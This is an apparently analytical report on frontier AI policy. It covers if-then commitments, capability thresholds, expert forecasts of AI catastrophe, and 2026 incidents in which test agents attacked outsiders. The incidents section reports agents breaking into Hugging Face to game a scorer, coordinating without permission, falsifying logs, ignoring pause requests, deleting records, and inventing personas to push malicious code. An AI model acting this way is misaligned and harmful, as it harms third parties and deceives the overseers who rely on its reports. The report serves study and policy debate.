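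Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic replaced that policy in February, after more than two years (Anthropic, 2026). It argued that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. The company now commits to delay in only two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally advanced model, and it cannot yet show that it has contained catastrophic risk. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have such a model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker than theirs.

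This leaves a gap when several careless companies are close together, which is probably when the danger is greatest. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to. It also has an incentive not to pause, because its shareholders are paying for recursive self-improvement, the same event that is supposed to trigger caution. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it.

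### A limit measured by predicting text

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed an agreement between companies, The Next Web reported. Developers would set limits, which would change over time, on how far AI may exceed human ability, and none would pass a limit before showing adequate safeguards. This is an if-then commitment for a whole industry, and it would address Anthropic's worry about pausing alone if the companies could agree on what to measure.

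OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Take a passage of *N* words and let *pᵢ* be the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*).

If the model gives every correct word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models score lower. Real models predict fragments of words, so fair comparisons must adjust for how each model splits text. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of which tasks are dangerous.

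Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He added that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

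That last objection seems the most serious. Months of training in breaking into computer systems could make a model far more dangerous without making it any better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article. Legal thresholds for training computation have a similar weakness. Perplexity might still serve as one measure alongside direct tests of hacking and research ability. A company whose model crossed the limit on any of these measures would have to show its safeguards.

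### Late alarms and false ones

A trigger has to fire early enough for the response to be ready. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow three- to eightfold in the year it might take to build a safeguard. The trigger should therefore be set between an eighth and a third of the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer for this purpose. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine the right size. That was probably true, but uncertainty about the size is a poor reason to set no figure at all.

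False alarms threaten the agreement to act. Suppose a test always detects a dangerous ability but also goes off for 5% of harmless models. After an alarm, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model had the ability should think it about 95% likely. A sceptic who started at 1% should raise their estimate to only about 17%. The sceptic would still think the alarm was probably false, even though both people accepted the trigger in advance and saw the same result. If the test went off for only one harmless model in a thousand, the sceptic's estimate would rise to about 91%.

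A commitment to act on a test result only postpones the argument unless the test is good enough to persuade the person who least expects that result. OpenAI has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because its tests could not rule that out. This makes it less likely that a danger is missed, but it will probably produce more false alarms as models become able to pass the easier tests.

Tests can also miss a danger, especially if a model performs badly on purpose. Anthropic warns that once AI systems have automated AI research, they might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and be capable of manipulating the evidence. The evidence used to decide whether to act would then come partly from the systems being assessed.

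### Companies as their own judges

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Senior management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside reviewers can see nearly everything and publish their criticisms, but they can't block a decision.

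Both policies also let a company's response depend on what its competitors do. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it announces the change, judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. These conditions offer some protection, but two companies could still end up with weak safeguards if they take turns relaxing them, each staying only slightly stricter than the other.

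Thresholds can also move as models approach them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines what people might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI showed what looked like deception. Models have since done so, and development has continued. The essay concludes that companies should pause now, as if they had made the promise. That conclusion is hasty, because people in 2020 were guessing which behaviours would turn out to be dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic similarly reconsidered its threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and adapt. It decided that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for stricter safeguards, and made it a prompt for further testing instead.

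When a company changes a threshold, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned from experience or is trying to avoid being bound by the old one. The company's explanation is more credible if it publishes its reasons before any of its models comes close to the threshold, and if people with no stake in the company agree with them. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether the safety arguments of all frontier developers are good enough.

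### How much evidence to demand

Some researchers want AI policy to follow scientific evidence more closely. Transformer, an AI newsletter, describes their call for a "blueprint" that matches conditions, such as specific capabilities or demonstrated harms, to policy responses. It notes that the blueprint closely resembles if-then commitments. The researchers also propose measures to take in the meantime, including incentives to test models before release, public disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers, who often break a company's terms of service when they try to get round a model's safeguards.

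In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that too high a standard of proof leads governments to ignore some risks. They point to tobacco companies around 1965 and fossil fuel companies around 1985, whose defenders used calls for better evidence to delay regulation. They think AI regulation should first help people find, study and debate the risks, and they propose 15 goals for doing so. In their view, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do substantially more.

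The two groups largely agree on that first step but disagree about what a government should do while the evidence is missing. If restrictions require strong proof and the developer controls most of the information, the developer has a reason not to look for that proof. A legislature could reverse that incentive by making missing evidence count against the developer. For example, it could treat a frontier model as having crossed a threshold unless its developer lets an independent evaluator test it by a set date. Evaluators would then produce the evidence sooner, and a developer with a harmless model would lose little.

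### Britain and China

Two governments made prominent AI announcements in November 2026, and neither went that far. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. That same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

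On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He also warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. That tipping point could serve as the trigger in an if-then commitment, but Burnham did not propose a test for it or say what measure would follow.

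The Chinese announcements contain no trigger either. But the essay in *Qiushi* and the British warning are about much the same event, AI self-improvement, so it is a natural candidate for a shared threshold. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds could serve as first drafts. Each government would need a way to verify the other's measurements. The most informative data would show how fast a company's unreleased models are improving, and Anthropic already withholds that kind of data from the public.

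## Whether experts' probability estimates can guide policy

When nobody can measure a risk directly, a government can ask experts how likely they think it is. For an AI catastrophe by 2030, their answers range from one in ten thousand to more than one in five. Much of that gap exists because the experts were asked about different events, but experts who answer the same question still disagree widely.

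### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers anonymously over several rounds. In September 2025 each expert gave estimates and could explain them. In October and again in November, the researchers showed the panel how everyone had answered and the reasons given, without names, and the experts could change their answers. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and seeing the reasons can clear up misunderstandings, but experts whose estimates move closer together in this way may still all be wrong.

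For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it could cause in the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

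| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

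Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Even with mitigations, it gave all 24 at least 5%. The intervals indicate how much the average estimate might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't account for the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group.

The rows also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and hacking, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident, so an AI system that helped someone make a pathogen could belong in either of the first two rows. If each of 18 independent risks had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way. They didn't ask experts for a combined probability, and the catastrophes are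 probably correlated.

The last column is easy to misread too. The researchers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so one expert may have imagined incident reporting and another a licensing scheme. The column shows that experts expect policy to help, but a government can't use it to estimate how much any particular policy would help.

Every expert also chose three of the 24 risks as top concerns. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had picked at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk, so the most common concern was chosen only about twice as often as by chance. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th as a concern but 20th in severity, possibly because only experts on a given risk rated its severity, whereas every expert could name it as a concern.

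### What a stricter definition explains

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Hadshar and the institute report that 169 forecasters went through four stages of prediction and debate. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi panel's estimate of 21.5% is about 60 times the higher figure and 2,000 times the lower one.

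But the 2022 tournament counted only events that killed about 800 million people, while the Delphi study required a million deaths. Suppose each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by a constant factor. Going from 1 million to 800 million takes 2.9 tenfold increases. A factor of 4 would bring 21.5% down to roughly 0.35%, and a factor of 14 would bring it down to 0.01%. Neither factor is absurd, so the difference in deaths alone could account for the whole gap.

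The Delphi study also counted financial losses, and its $100 billion threshold is less extreme than it sounds. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progressed slowly. At that rate, the total would pass $100 billion within four years. These figures include crimes that don't involve AI, but a large rise in AI-assisted fraud might be enough to reach the threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, more than others. A minister therefore can't tell from the 21.5% estimate whether to prepare for a million deaths or for a large rise in fraud.

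Forecasters disagree even when they answer the same question, so a stricter definition would not resolve all of their disagreement. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave practically zero. Participants had months to persuade each other and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

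### The panels of 2026

The institute now repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, makes it possible to change the definition while keeping the panel the same.

| Event caused by AI | Deadline | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies, slow AI progress | 2030 | 0.08% |
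| More than 10% of humanity dies, rapid AI progress | 2030 | 1% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies, slow AI progress | 2100 | 2% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies, rapid AI progress | 2100 | 10% |

The experts gave the smaller event a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, assuming it happens at all. Multiplying that by their 62% probability that it happens at all gives about 16%, which is 16 to 200 times their figures for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030. So the definition probably explains most of the gap between the Delphi study and the tournaments. The Delphi panel still looks more pessimistic, because it gave a similar probability to a single category of risk with a much higher threshold for deaths. It may have been more worried, or it may have been considering harms such as democratic collapse, which the institute's question left out.

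Superforecasters put the probability of the smaller event at 70%, slightly higher than the experts did, while the public put it at 35%. So although superforecasters and experts differed eightfold over extinction in 2022, they roughly agree about harms that are more like ones people have already seen.

The experts' estimates also depend heavily on the speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert's estimate is about twelve times as high in the rapid scenario for 2030, and about five times as high for 2100. Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one. The panel answered before OpenAI's agents broke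 into Hugging Face in July, so its estimates don't take that event into account.

### Numbers without a reference class or a model

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such estimates in policy, at least for existential risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they ask how a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic. A car insurer can point to a reference class, such as past accidents among similar drivers. For human extinction through AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither helps to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

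A probability estimate can be based on a precise model instead of a reference class. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate the chance of an impact larger than any on record. Nobody has a comparable model of AI development and how governments will respond to it, so experts' estimates rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

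A good track record can make someone's judgement credible, but not about rare events, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always gives an event's true probability. Forecaster G does too, except that G gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of events. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, G's expected score on those events is worse by around 0.01, so the average difference over all events is about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. After *N* forecasts, luck still shifts the average score by about √(0.1/*N*), so it takes on the order of 100 million forecasts to get this well below 0.0001. Under the Brier score, which squares the errors, it takes about a trillion. G could therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000 without anyone ever detecting it from the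 scores.

Track records on ordinary questions don't settle which group's estimates to prefer either. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that anyone using the 2022 estimates should prefer the superforecasters' figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored participants on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well overall. This result removes one reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the specialists' 3%, but it doesn't show that the specialists' figure is better.

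Reference classes for AI exist, but they give very different answers. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, combined several in different ways and got starting probabilities of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. That range is too wide to set a budget, but even its lower end is far above the 1 in 10 million that one critic of early action has guessed for the next ten years.

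### Refusing to estimate

A government that refuses to use these estimates still has to decide what to do. If it declines to spend £1 billion on a measure that would halve the chance of a £1 trillion loss, it is acting as if that chance were below 0.2%. Writing that figure down at least lets other people challenge it.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related point that if the forecasts are so unreliable, the two can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI is unnecessary or would increase the risk. Their principle that a state needs a strong justification for limiting freedom settles who should bear the risk of a mistake, but it doesn't make their own forecast more reliable.

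Policymakers also need to know how much a measure would change the risk. Another reader pointed out that this is fairly clear for asteroids, since scientists can estimate what would happen if nobody intervened. For AI, it is hard to say what "no mitigation" would mean, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to meet customers' demand for products that follow instructions.

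Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a convincing argument against banning a technology because a survey produced an estimate of 10% rather than 1%, but it does not support treating the probability as zero.

### Who answers, and how the question shapes the answer

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much estimates can depend on who is asked. Before an event at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment from AI at 40–60%. When AI researchers answered a very similar question in 2023, their median was 5%. The wording and format differed slightly, and AI had improved in the meantime, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried about AI than most people.

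A milder form of this could have affected the Delphi study. Some experts nominated themselves, and only 163 of the 826 invitations that the researchers could track led to a completed survey. Experts also rated the severity of only the risks they claimed to know about, and people may study a danger because it worries them. Company hype is a less likely explanation, since only nine of the experts said they worked at frontier AI companies.

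The answer format can also push estimates up. Someone unsure how to divide 100 points among five levels of harm might give each level 20, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. The experts did not simply divide their points equally, which would have given an average severity of 3 out of 5, since their average for the top risks was about 3.5. But someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand would have to give the top level a hundredth of a point, and few people think in such units. The researchers also showed each expert the panel's earlier answers, which can draw later answers towards the average.

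Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change experts' estimates. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date in one survey differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about AI that can do most human jobs or about the full automation of labour. Researchers can also misread their own questions. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics noticed that it had presented experts' predictions of other people's judgements as probabilities of the event itself.

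Some biases make the risk look smaller. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the main obstacle is compiling the list of possible catastrophes, because analysts tend to imagine only dangers that resemble past ones. Experts don't estimate the probability of events that the questionnaire leaves out. The paper proposes generating scenarios systematically before anyone estimates their likelihood.

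Averages can also hide a divided panel. An average of 21.5% could mean that everyone chose a figure close to it, or that a quarter of the panel chose 80% and the rest chose 2%. In that second case, a policy designed for 21.5% would suit neither group. The 2023 survey of AI researchers leaned towards the second pattern, since its mean was 16.2%, more than three times its median. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in forecasts. The Delphi experts differed most over the probability of catastrophe, and misalignment was among the most divisive risks. Some of them doubted that AI systems could have goals of their own.

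### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for where opposing arguments diverge. They used a group of language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal claim or a value judgement. They then compared optimists' and pessimists' arguments in pairs and identified the root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers resolved all the others.

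Of the root disagreements about existential risk, 40% concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. For example, LeCun and the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks good AI systems can contain bad ones, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final. Research can test parts of this disagreement, such as whether one AI system reliably catches another's attempts to deceive, but not whether people would recover from a disaster that has never happened.

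Values may matter more than the 11% figure suggests. The study covered guests' predictions, and almost everyone opposes extinction. An argument about whether to delay a cancer treatment to reduce that risk would probably expose more differences in values. Speakers also leave many value judgements unstated, which the models had to infer.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many of the differences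 came from general views of how the world works, well beyond AI.

So evidence could in principle settle most of the disagreement, but much of that evidence may come too late to help a government decide now. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are an exception. In a 2025 survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites, a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30% or less. An OpenAI model solved one of them, Navier–Stokes, the next year. This is a good reason to give less weight to the second group's other forecasts of AI's abilities, although it doesn't prove that group wrong, since events with a 30% chance often happen.

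### Ordering, disagreement and thresholds

Policymakers can use estimates to rank risks roughly. The Delphi intervals overlap too much to show whether dangerous capabilities are a greater risk than centralisation of power, and different experts rated each risk. Agreement between separate panels is more informative. Cyberattacks rank near the top in both the Delphi study and LEAP. LEAP's forecasters named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as the most likely sources of a major harm event. This agreement supports making cyber defence a high priority, even if both panels' percentages are wrong.

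Experts' probability estimates are more useful for finding out what people disagree about than for guiding policy directly. The gap between LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios suggests that a government would learn more from measuring how fast AI is improving than from polling experts again about extinction. Asking the same people the same question repeatedly can also show which events change their minds.

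Estimates are least suitable as thresholds for compulsory measures. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Delphi team, calls a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" under most established risk-management frameworks. But in the study, Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparison and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, and a law that took effect at 10% would depend on choices like that one.

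People also disagree about whether a given probability is alarming or reassuring. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described her view as techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call a view techno-optimistic only if the estimate were about a thousand times lower.

They are more favourable to forecasts of observable milestones, such as AI's effect on particular jobs, because forecasters can build up a meaningful record on them. Such milestones would also make better triggers, though they need careful wording. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count, because Anthropic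 had already released the models.

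## What incidents with AI agents show about loss of control

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's research network, though nobody had asked them to. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, then disclosed that agents in their tests had also attacked outsiders. These cases are the best evidence so far on loss of control, but people who agree on the facts draw very different conclusions from them.

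### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that no other route would count. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the exercises had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

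OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents without many of the safeguards that protect its public products, and intended most of them to work alone. On 8 July, agents that were stuck began leaving messages for other agents. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

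The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many people assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but METR found that they already had them. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the exercises. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. The break-in gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

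The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and login credentials. From 13 to 19 July, agents went on to gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI was slow to notice that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July, agents caused an outage, but the people who handled it didn't know what the May observations meant, and testing soon resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A security alert on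 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and it disclosed this publicly two days later.

### The limits of METR's investigation

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, which covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI set the period, which excluded the events of May and most of the attack on its own network. The investigators also agreed not to examine the questions that matter most to anyone worried about loss of control: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

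The investigators couldn't run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found the analysis agents unreliable and too ready to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and couldn't rule out that the analysis agents had deliberately misled it.

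METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR says it marked every important redaction, but acknowledges that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about the text.

The scale and sequence of the attack are therefore much better established than the motive. METR inferred the motive from the reasoning that agents write out as they work. That reasoning is useful evidence, but it doesn't always match what drives a model's behaviour.

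### Anthropic's four incidents and AISI's one

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. All four occurred in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected.

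- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, which had a similar name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it worked out that they were real.
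- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its view after further experiments, in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning as well as the faulty set-up. It found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide anything and no aim beyond the exercise. A search of 481 million transcripts turned up no other case as serious.

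AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs with seven models in late July. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agents had not escaped from anything. AISI has found no resulting harm.

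### A warning shot or an industrial accident

OpenAI calls the July breach a "warning shot", evidence that agents without proper safeguards can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, went much further in a personal assessment. Six months earlier, a typical case of cheating was a single agent editing a test to pass it. She wrote that the July breach felt more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within about six months, agents will probably be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company, which could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while the company handed over more and more of its work to AI.

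The Foundation for American Innovation compares the breach with the Morris worm of 1988. A graduate student wrote a program to measure the size of the early internet, and a bug made it spread until it had disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The accident led to the first computer emergency response team, announced about five weeks later with four part-time staff. A wider network of these teams took more than 15 years to build. The foundation wants a similar network for incidents with AI agents and warns that banning whole categories of experiment would hold back progress without making anyone safer.

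Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it attributes human qualities to software and obscures other problems, such as poor disclosure. According to the article, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki in May to exchange messages and posed as its administrator. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months without telling the public. The article isn't complacent about the technology, and also covers researchers' growing calls for a slowdown.

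If the breach was an accident of this kind, similar incidents should happen mainly where engineers have left safeguards off or set impossible tasks, and should become rare once companies fix both problems. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. All six attacks on outsiders that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed happened in tests with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI later found that running its models with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in a similar test. It also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

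If the breach was a warning of loss of control, we would expect agents to keep exceeding their authority even in well-designed tests, and to do it more skilfully as models improve. Some evidence supports this too. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and joined it anyway. One stopped because it thought the next step would do real harm, then carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. In AISI's tests, some agents attacked outsiders even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

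In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Misalignment therefore doesn't always get worse as models improve, although 30% is still alarmingly high. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the exercise was simulated, so the 30% figure may poorly predict how they would treat a real company.

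Both readings could be right about July, since the agents could have been able to reach Hugging Face because of poor engineering and tried to because they were misaligned. The readings conflict over what comes next. Cotra's "more than halfway" is impossible to check, because nobody knows how far away a takeover is or whether each stage would be as hard as the last. Her forecast about hidden operations is much more useful, because evaluators can test it by building a replica of an AI company's network and measuring how long agents stay hidden in it. If the strongest agents are still found quickly at the end of February 2027, she will have been wrong about the timing. If they stay hidden, companies won't be able to learn from accidents they haven't noticed, and the Morris worm will look like a poor comparison.

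### What the incidents establish

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents took harmful actions that nobody had authorised | Shown by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI |
| Agents coordinated without permission | Shown on a large scale at OpenAI and a small scale at AISI; Anthropic found none |
| The attacks had real victims | Shown at OpenAI and Anthropic; AISI's agents targeted real people, but AISI found no harm |
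| Agents tried to conceal what they did | Shown in limited form at OpenAI and AISI; Anthropic found none |
| Agents escaped lastingly from human control | Not shown |
| Agents aimed to take power | Not shown |

To conceal their actions, the agents at OpenAI experimented with falsifying the records of them. METR estimates that at least 7% of the transcripts contained this falsification, all of it small in scale and easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, but people read the same records. METR thinks agents probably didn't manage to erase past records during the week it studied, but it can't rule out that they did so later.

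In these cases, the agents came closest to trying to take power when they sought access. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own exercises and collected credentials and information that might be useful to the group. This is an example of instrumental convergence, though the agents did all of it to pass a test. The group was also divided. Agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

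The breach fits the UN Panel's broad definition of loss of control, since for several days nobody at OpenAI was directing or constraining the agents. It doesn't meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because OpenAI could begin shutting down the test runs on the day of the alert. The report found that AI systems lacked the capability for loss of control, but that finding predates all the incidents disclosed this summer, so it doesn't establish what the July agents could do.

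### How cheating spreads between agents

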